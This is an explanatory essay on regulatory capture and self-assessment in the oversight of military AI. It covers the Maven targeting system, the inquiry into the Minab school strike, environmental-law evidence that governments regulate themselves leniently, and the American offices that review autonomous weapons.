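# Capture risk in military AI oversight: who runs the safety assessments and what stops them being gamed

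## What an accountability framework does and what capture means

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence reports to picking out targets. An accountability framework is the set of rules and bodies for assessing, reporting on and, if necessary, correcting decisions about military AI systems, such as decisions to buy a system, field it or use it in a particular strike. The overseer is the body that runs the framework. The assessor is the person or team that carries out a particular assessment, and the assessed party is whoever built the system or took the decision. An assessment is a self-assessment if the assessed party carries it out or controls the assessor.

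Capture is the steady shift of oversight away from its stated purpose and towards the interests of the assessed party or another powerful party. The idea comes from the study of railways, airlines and trucking, and needs some adjusting to fit a defence ministry.

### What armed forces use AI for

Target recommendation drew much of the attention in 2026 because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February. The American system is the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it is used. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator picks a target and compares the weapons that could hit it by time to strike,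 distance and fuel. The operator then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. In May, Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, told Congress that the total had passed 13,000 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). By late March, a strike on a school in Minab had already raised doubts about the Pentagon's whole AI targeting effort (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

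An autonomous weapon is one that chooses its own targets and attacks them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Russia's V2U drone, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* ranks ahead of its rivals, is probably the closest to one in the field. The paper is inconsistent about how close, stating first that no one has yet fielded a drone that operates entirely by itself and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The United States is organising for the same kind of war. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the timetable for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months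 before.

Ukraine's Delta system is the best current example of AI in intelligence analysis. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through chatbots, and it applies AI to the live video.

The newest category is the general-purpose language model running on classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic's Claude was the first such model inside Maven, where analysts could question it in ordinary language and ask for possible courses of action. The Pentagon began to remove it after a dispute over contract limits. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic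 by October*, quoted a senior official in September as saying that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven's users now used OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes reports that the Pentagon has even used AI to evaluate whether a strike is legal, which, if true, means that AI has taken over part of the checking.

These categories overlap. Maven recommends targets, sorts intelligence and runs language models, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, as the Pentagon's AI chief put it to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A rule that covers only drones and missiles would miss Maven. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy* argues that the legal definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that picks the target as well as the munition that hits it.

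### The five steps

Any accountability framework, whoever runs it, has to get through the same work.

1. Set a standard. Someone writes down what counts as safe and lawful. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomy in weapons, requires testing to ensure that a system functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it.
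2. Gather evidence: test results, system logs, strike footage, interviews with operators.
3. Assess. The assessor compares the evidence with the standard and reaches a finding.
4. Report. The finding goes to someone who can use it, whether a commander, a minister, a parliament or the public.
5. Act. Someone with authority fixes the system, restricts it or withdraws it. If that person goes ahead despite an adverse finding, the decision is an override.

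A failure at any one step can undo the other four. For example, an excellent test proves little if the standard is weak, and an honest finding changes nothing if it is withheld. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance on civilian AI from a US Commerce Department agency, suggests that auditors should check whether a system is fit for its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context". These contexts can differ considerably. An army may buy a drone for open country and then have to fight in a town, and an assessor whose standard covers only open country will pass the drone even if it is unfit for use in towns.

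NTIA concludes that self-assessment is a good starting point but unlikely to be enough. It says developers have the best access to the relevant material, and their methods are currently more mature than those of outside evaluators. But developers may be more forgiving of their own work, and often nobody outside sees the results.

Three kinds of overseer can run the five steps. A state body, such as a ministry's test office, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, can usually compel people in its own country to answer. An international body works for several states and depends on what they agree to show it. An AI company relies on its contract terms and on what it can see of how customers use its models.

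### Where the idea of capture comes from

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, though most people had assumed it was meant to protect the public. His reasoning starts from the state's power to compel, which no firm has. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, so an industry will usually prefer that the state use this power to keep rivals out, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

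Stigler's example was the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had one, and the railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler found that states set looser limits where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long (and trucks less of a threat) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The link with good roads isn't evidence of capture by itself, since an honest highway engineer would also allow heavier trucks on better surfaces.

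Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an economics magazine, puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

The most careful reply is the one by Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They object to Stigler's habit of working back from who gained by a rule to who must have arranged it. Every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges it has to:

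- state a model of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the special one;
- show that the special interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it benefited from the regulator's decisions, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because he thought it would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. The letter contains only one interested man's prediction, though scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence of capture. The Civil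 Aeronautics Board is a stronger case, because when Stigler wrote, it had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss say it seems to come closest to full proof of any American case, but even there they find the evidence of what the airlines did elusive.

Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. In weak capture, the special interest reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Capture can produce more rules, but firms can also use it to get rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This is the form to expect in military AI, because a supplier or programme office usually wants a quick pass from an assessor.

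Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard of proof may cause observers to miss some real cases. That trade-off is reasonable when the purpose is to accuse someone. But the designer of a framework can decide that a supplier should not pay the test office's staff without first proving that the supplier has captured the office.

### Money, careers, information and outlook

Money is the most obvious route to capture. An assessor has a reason to find little wrong if its next contract depends on the party it is assessing. A test office has the same incentive if the weapons programme controls its budget.

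Career incentives can also lead to capture, though more slowly. The familiar example is the revolving door, in which regulators leave for well-paid jobs in the industry they used to regulate. Armed forces can create similar incentives without any company being involved, because the officer who tests a system this year may serve next year under the general who championed it.

Even an honest assessor can depend on the assessed party for information. That party holds the logs, the code and the strike footage, and it decides what to hand over. On a classified network, the assessor may have no other source.

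The fourth route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. People who work together for long enough come to use the same words and count the same things as success. Stanley told Congress that the Maven team had embedded engineers with the troops to learn how they worked, which sounds like good engineering. In his statement he measured success by figures such as targets struck, users added and weeks cut to hours, and he gave no error rate. He said the question now is "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. An assessor who worked alongside them for two years would probably start to measure success the same way. Stanley's job is to field the system, so his speaking as its advocate is not evidence of capture. The shared outlook becomes a problem if everyone else with access to the system also has the job of fielding it.

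### Why the military case is different

In the textbook case of capture, an industry pressures the agency that regulates it on behalf of the public. In the military case, the state fills nearly every role, because the ministry that wants the weapon also writes the rules for it, buys it, tests it and uses it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), for example, covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment of autonomous weapons. It applies to the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's own inspector general, and a deputy secretary of the same department approved it.

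So pressure on an assessor can come from inside the government, without any company's involvement. Carpenter and Moss write of "industry" for convenience but accept that other interests, such as labour unions, can also capture a regulator. An armed service that badly wants a new drone seems to be one such interest. Companies have a stake too. Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in 2025, and the supplier and the buyer will generally agree on fielding quickly. When they disagree, the buyer can punish the supplier, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

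Not all government pressure is capture. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could put American troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. That concern about the standard is serious, but an elected president gave the order, and anyone can read it and object. Carpenter and Moss think this sort of loosening, which has some backing from voters, is less likely to count as capture than loosening inside an agency. It would be a clearer case of capture if the directive stayed the same but a test office repeatedly passed weapons that did not meet it.

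The public interest still has to be defined. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests basing the definition on statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For weapons, the natural equivalents are the laws of war and the state's own published rules. These are a better guide than domestic public opinion because many of the people a faulty targeting system would kill live abroad and cannot vote in the country that bought it.

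### What capture is not

An overseer can make mistakes without being captured. In a hypothetical case, a ministry team must decide whether a drone that recognises armoured vehicles is fit to field.

Suppose the team tests the drone only in summer because nobody thought of snow, and the drone fails in January. The year before, the same team rejected a good radio because someone misread a table. This is incompetence, which better training would help. We can recognize it because the team makes mistakes in both directions, approving bad equipment and rejecting good equipment.

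Or suppose two assessors look at the same test results, which show the drone mistaking a bus for a troop carrier once in every 200 passes. One would accept this if an operator checks each target. The other doesn't trust a tired operator to catch the error. Both record their reasons, and their chief sides with the first. On the next system, the chief sides with the second. These are honest disagreements, and if a framework treated every one as a scandal, assessors would soon become unwilling to record them.

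Gaming means meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. Here the supplier discovers that the test range always uses the same twelve vehicles, and trains the drone on photographs of them. The drone scores 99 per cent on the range but cannot tell a tractor from a tank anywhere else. The supplier fooled assessors who were acting in good faith, so the fix is to change the test.

Now suppose that the drone fails and the programme director has the pass mark lowered, then has it lowered again when the next model fails. An assessor who objected in writing is moved to a job running a warehouse, and her successor writes no objections. This is capture, because the director made each change on purpose and every change favoured fielding. Capture can also grow out of gaming. If the assessors learn about the twelve vehicles and keep using them because the director prefers it, new vehicles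 will no longer solve the problem.

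## Finding where a government judges its own decisions

The programme director in the drone example could lower the pass mark and move the assessor because he controlled every step after the test. A designer can write down who does what to find such arrangements before anyone misbehaves.

### The role map

Take a single decision, such as one strike or the approval of one drone. A whole programme is too large, because different people will have decided different parts of it. Then answer five questions:

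1. Who made the decision?
2. Who holds the evidence about it?
3. Who assesses it?
4. Who releases the result?
5. Who must act on the result?

Each answer should name an office and, if possible, the person who heads it. "The Pentagon" is too broad, because it would fit all five questions. The next step is to look for names that appear more than once, since those offices or people may be in a position to protect their own decisions.

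People in different posts can still share a boss, so it helps to note who appoints and promotes each of them. In a defence ministry, these lines of authority all eventually meet at the minister, but an assessor has much more freedom if the minister is the only superior they share with the assessed party than if both report to the same colonel.

A name that appears more than once on the map is a warning, but it doesn't prove there is a problem. For example, the unit that flew a drone will naturally hold its flight logs, so the map only shows that someone else needs a right to copy them.

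### Seven ways to bend a result

Someone who appears twice on the map may be able to bend the result at any of these points:

- Scope: leave the awkward question out of the inquiry.
- Assessor: choose someone friendly, or someone too junior to insist.
- Evidence: withhold the logs, or classify them.
- Standard: judge the decision by a weaker rule than the one in force when it was made.
- Timing: delay the finding until nobody can use it.
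- Release: publish a flattering summary, or nothing.
- Follow-up: accept the finding and change nothing.

If a ministry weakens the standard, the old text usually survives, so anyone can compare the two versions. A narrow scope is harder to notice because few investigators list the questions they didn't ask. It is therefore worth asking first for the terms of reference, the document that sets an inquiry's questions.

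### The Minab strike: what is on the record

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least two missiles. Teachers had been phoning parents to fetch their children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and had once belonged to it. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Livingstone, found that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016.

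The death toll depends on the source.

| Who counted | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | March | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor | April | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | By July | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157, including 123 children |

The lower figures are probably more accurate. The prosecutor works for a government that had good reason to keep the number high, but he cut it by 12. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of his 156 dead, and later identified 157 by name. The figure of 168 is still used. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, cited it as a reported toll in March (OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026)), and Iran's footballers wore it on gold pins when they arrived at the World Cup, two months after the prosecutor had revised it.

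The timeline in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) shows that President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. He did so in March, after footage had shown a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have. Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. By June Trump was saying, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." But late that month he told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us," according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

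The military has come closer to an admission. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. On 19 May he said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Together with the footage, this leaves little doubt about who fired.

Central Command commissioned the inquiry and was reviewing its findings by the start of July. Cooper had promised to publish them once the work was done, and Hegseth said in late June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

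Members of Congress pressed for the findings several times. Six Democratic senators asked in March how the strike had happened, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said Congress had not received enough information. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. On 23 October the report was still unpublished and the Pentagon had announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This may have changed since.

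The only full public finding by an official body comes from outside the United States. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it worked without American evidence. It reached the same finding about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out.

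News accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, and Shalev both quote "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building, which is easy to misread. According to the passages he quotes, the Americans meant to hit that building and were reckless about checking what it was, a failure the mission called "beyond mere negligence". He quotes nothing to show that anyone knowingly fired at a school. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

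### What rests on unnamed officials

Most newspaper reporting on the causes relies on anonymous sources. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they saw or why they talked, and their accounts do not all agree.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Central Command had taken its coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the base. One official told the AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years earlier, but the people who prepare targets did not know. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and computer systems that did not exchange data.

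CNN's sources gave a harsher version in July. They said senior commanders had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and had bypassed them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* gives the reason as "expediency". If these accounts are right, somebody chose to bypass the warnings, whereas a missed note is bad record-keeping for which perhaps no single commander is to blame.

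In September Bloomberg reported on the inquiry's contents. The Russian daily Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarised the causes as outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time and too much trust in AI. EconoTimes adds that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, recommended the site for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

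Others had played down the software's role. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error probably did not come from new technology. Former officials gave Semafor a similar account, which Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he had no published findings to draw on.

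These versions conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the database called the building a military site, the software turned a human error into a recommendation. It is unclear whether operators would have caught the error without Maven. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which would leave operators little time to question how old an entry is. An assessor could test this by checking the logs for whether the screen showed the date of the imagery and how long the operator looked at it. Anthropic, which supplied the language model inside Maven, apparently could not run such a test. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know if or how its software had helped to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

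The account of the inquiry itself also comes from unnamed officials. After a notable strike, the DIA would almost always carry out a full intelligence review, the third phase of a battle damage assessment. CNN reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered one for Minab. Its sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used the information.

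A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review because the case needed an investigator outside Central Command with no ties to any agency involved in the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April, and the official said that the delay since then came from errors going back years, according to Egypt Independent. But another source told CNN that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months.

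### The map for Minab

With these facts, the five questions have the following answers.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Made the decision | Central Command, under Hegseth |
| Holds the evidence | Central Command (interviews and strike records) and the DIA (the target database) |
| Assesses it | An unnamed general from outside Central Command, whose findings Central Command reviews |
| Releases the result | Hegseth's Pentagon |
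| Must act on it | Hegseth, Central Command and the DIA |

Central Command appears in four of the five rows. Bringing in a general from elsewhere was a real safeguard, because the general does not depend on Cooper for a next posting. But the general still reports to the command that fired the missiles, and both work for Hegseth, who appears in three rows.

The official explanation has some support, because the usual review would have asked the DIA to examine a strike that relied on its own database. That was a good reason not to leave the judgement to the agency, but less of a reason to do without its analysis. As one of CNN's sources pointed out, a DIA review would not have decided who was at fault but could have served as evidence. The general could have ordered the review and allowed for the agency's interest in protecting itself when weighing the findings.

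The inquiry's scope may be its most serious weak point, because it could find the database at fault without examining why nobody was checking it. After taking office, Hegseth cut back the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon had set up at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the AP on the record that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said the lists were already well known to be out of date, so the cuts did not create the problem. Lawfare argued that the inquiry should consider whether Hegseth's changes contributed to the attack. That would require a general to investigate the defence secretary, who decides when the report comes out.

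The timing is suspicious but not conclusive. Errors that built up over years take longer to trace than those behind a single drone strike in Kabul. But the Pentagon could have accepted responsibility in March and published the causes later. If Bloomberg's sources are right that there was a plan to wait for an election, that plan had nothing to do with tracing errors. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the inquiry applied a weak standard or whether anyone will act on its findings, because both depend on a document that the public had not seen by late October.

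None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Minab is one case and the evidence of intent comes from anonymous sources. The case does show that a few officials could skew the result if they wanted to, and that they have left outsiders no way to check whether they did.

### Evidence from environmental law

To show that governments generally go easy on themselves, researchers have to compare how regulators treat public and private bodies that do the same work under the same rules, because one bad case cannot establish a pattern. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro made this comparison in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016).

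American environmental law suits the purpose because cities and other public bodies own many of the same kinds of facility as private firms. Konisky and Teodoro studied more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They statistically compared how often public and private owners broke the rules and how the regulator responded.

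Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act and 20 per cent more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations and were 29 per cent more likely to break the monitoring rules.

Regulators also punished public facilities less than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were 20 per cent less likely to pay a fine, though only 1 per cent less likely to receive a punitive sanction of any kind. Public water utilities were 3 per cent less likely to face formal enforcement.

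Konisky and Teodoro argue that this happens because the usual penalties work badly on governments. A fine on a city utility falls on taxpayers or customers rather than shareholders. Public managers can also resist a regulator through political channels that private firms mostly lack. Some of the leniency may be sensible, since a regulator may decide that a fine on a public hospital would mostly hurt patients. The comparison is also observational, so public and private facilities could differ in ways the statistics miss, such as age or poverty.

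Applying this to weapons takes some care. The regulators in the study were mostly state agencies, and the facilities mostly belonged to local governments, so the two sides had different bosses and budgets. A defence ministry that assesses its own strike lacks that separation and would probably be more lenient, though nobody has measured this. The study could also count only the violations that regulators had recorded. If officials inspect their own side less closely, the true gap is larger than the figures show. Unrecorded violations are likely to be the bigger problem in military AI, where the assessed party often holds all the evidence.

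### Why no one should judge their own cause

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua* means that no one should be a judge in their own case. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), the English judge Edward Coke objected to the London College of Physicians fining an unlicensed doctor, because the college kept part of the fine. The argument behind the maxim has four premises.

1. People with a stake in a judgement tend to lean towards the answer that suits them, often without noticing.
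2. The facts or the rule leave enough room for that lean to change the result.
3. Nobody else can reliably spot the lean and correct it afterwards.
4. Someone with less of a stake is available, and can judge well enough at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, someone else should judge. The environmental figures give some support to the first, which also fits most people's experience of judging their own work.

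The second varies from case to case. If a drone needs 95 per cent to pass and scores 80, its maker can't do much about it except change the test. Judging a strike leaves far more room for interpretation, because the laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions and people disagree about what was feasible. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to meet that duty, and the UN mission called the failure reckless. A commander could look at the same database and conclude that the strike was an honest mistake.

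Secrecy makes the third premise very strong in military cases. A civil court gives its reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn its rulings. If an inquiry and its evidence are both classified, bias in the judgement may stay hidden for decades.

A government's judgment of its own decisions is also hard to trust, even when the judge is fair. If the Pentagon's inquiry turns out to be thorough and correct, many people in Iran and quite a few in the US Congress would still doubt it, and they'd have reason to. A government that wants to be believed when it is innocent needs an assessor it does not control.

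The fourth premise is the weakest. Even Türk, who called for an "impartial" investigation of Minab, said the duty to investigate lay with the attacking forces (The National, 2026). Those forces have the records and can order witnesses to talk.

### When self-judging is worth the bias

The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule attacked the maxim in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). He accepts that self-judging causes bias, but argues that impartiality is one good among several and that constitutions often give up some of it to get more of another. Each house of Congress judges the elections of its own members, for instance, because a president or court with that power could decide who sits in the legislature. Federal agencies may investigate a case and also rule on it, partly because they have the expertise. Sometimes giving the decision to another body creates the same conflict there.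 If Congress decided how far the Supreme Court's powers extend, instead of the court itself, Congress would be judging a dispute about its own powers too.

So on Vermeule's view, the designer should weigh the bias against the benefits of self-judging, which may be expertise, speed or the independence of another branch of government. Whether self-judging is justified for military AI depends on which of these benefits is involved.

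Expertise is a good reason to let insiders take part. The engineers who built a targeting system will usually find a fault in its logs sooner than an outsider would, and the officers who ran a strike know what their screens showed. An outside assessor who ignored them would make mistakes. But the assessor can get expertise by interviewing the engineers or hiring people who used to do their job, so the engineers don't need to write the finding or decide when to release it.

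Speed is a better reason, within limits. An operator with a few minutes to approve a strike has to judge its lawfulness on the spot, because no outside body could answer in time. A commander who suspects that a target database is wrong should likewise suspend its use that day and leave the debate for later. This carries little risk of bias, because the commander is acting against the command's own interest. The case for speed weakens once the emergency has passed. At Minab, it would have justified a quick internal review in March to protect other buildings on the target list, but it does not justify Central Command's control of a review that was still unpublished nearly eight months after the strike.

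The need to keep branches of government independent rarely justifies letting a defence ministry assess its own forces, because both belong to the same branch. It can justify letting a parliament decide which secret files its committees may read. If a committee had to ask the ministry, the ministry would control the committee's work, so it is better for parliament to decide, even though it will tend to favour its own powers. The same argument applies to an inspector general who chooses staff without the minister's approval.

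A ministry that wants to judge its own decisions should therefore have to say which of these benefits it expects and why an outsider could not provide it. Self-judging is easiest to accept for a first decision that someone else can reopen, but only if the people who make that decision keep the records and cannot block the review.

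## When the state runs the oversight

A state that wants someone other than the decision-maker to check its military AI can choose from several offices. An office closer to the decision usually sees more of the evidence, but it also has more to lose from an unwelcome finding. The table lists seven offices in order of distance from the decision. Where their powers differ between countries, it gives the American ones.

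| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Whatever the supplier hands over, including failed tests | Its own system, at any time | The service that sets its deadline and promotes its staff |
| Ministry review board | The file that the programme office prepares | Development or fielding | The minister, who can waive or rewrite its rules |
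| Separate test office | Test plans, raw data and the tests themselves | A test with a poor plan, but not a purchase | The minister, through staff and budget |
| Inspector general | Almost any record in the ministry | Nothing directly | The minister, who can block some inquiries, and the president |
| National auditor | Records it asks for, sometimes after a long wait | Nothing directly | The ministry, by delay, and the legislature that funds it |
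| Legislature | What the ministry reports, and what witnesses tell it | Almost anything, by cutting money or passing a law | Its own majority, if that party also holds the ministry |
| Courts | Evidence in cases that someone is entitled to bring | A decision that breaks the law | The government, by claiming secrecy |

The programme office and the review board have the most direct power to stop a system, and they belong to the organisation that wants it.

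### Inspectors, auditors, legislators and judges

An inspector general works inside the ministry but can open files without the programme's permission. American law lets the defence secretary block an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, and targeting software involves both. He must tell Congress if he blocks one. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

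The US national auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for Congress and can embarrass the Pentagon but can't give it orders. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that testers should have a say in how a programme buys its weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

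Congress can cut off a programme's money, but it depends heavily on what the Pentagon tells it. The number of reports it demands from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020 (Fortune, 2026), more than any committee is likely to read closely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said at an event that he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a draft report in five hours instead of 200. This is a sensible way to produce reports that nobody reads, but it risks missing problems that a junior official who spends weeks on a report sometimes notices, such as figures that don't add up. A draft made from the department's own papers will also tend to omit whatever they omit.

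Courts are the most independent of the seven but usually the least willing to act in weapons cases. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and the owners sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the decision to strike was a political question that judges could not review. Secrecy is the other obstacle. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, three widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and seemed to contain few secrets. A supplier can sue over its own treatment, as Anthropic did, but such a suit protects the supplier's rights and only incidentally anyone else's.

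### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 creates the ministry review board. The steps below come from the 2023 version, which the president told the Pentagon to update in a June 2026 memorandum.

1. The programme office works out whether the weapon needs a senior review at all. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt. So are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.
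2. Before formal development, three officials must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. The service develops the weapon and tests it in realistic conditions, and its lawyers review whether it is lawful.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
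5. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one.

This sign-off is a real check on an armed service that has become too attached to a drone, since none of the signatories works for the service. It is a much weaker check on the defence secretary, because the under secretaries all work for him.

The exemption in the first step matters for AI. With Maven, a person picks the target and orders the strike, so the directive probably doesn't require senior review of the system, however much the operator relies on its recommendations.

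Waivers are the obvious way to avoid the process, and Congress has tried to make them harder to hide. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorises Pentagon spending and sets many of the department's rules. Lawfare says section 1061 lets Congress see more of the department's legal analysis. Neither measure gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon.

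### The test office and its cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the Pentagon's separate test office. Congress created the post in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The armed services still run their own tests, but for large programmes the director must approve the plan before operational testing starts and report the results to the secretary of defense and Congress before full-scale production. The secretary can go ahead with production despite a damning report, but Congress will know that he did.

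On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office that would take it from 94 staff to about 45. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* lists the original staff as 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, and the reduced staff as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

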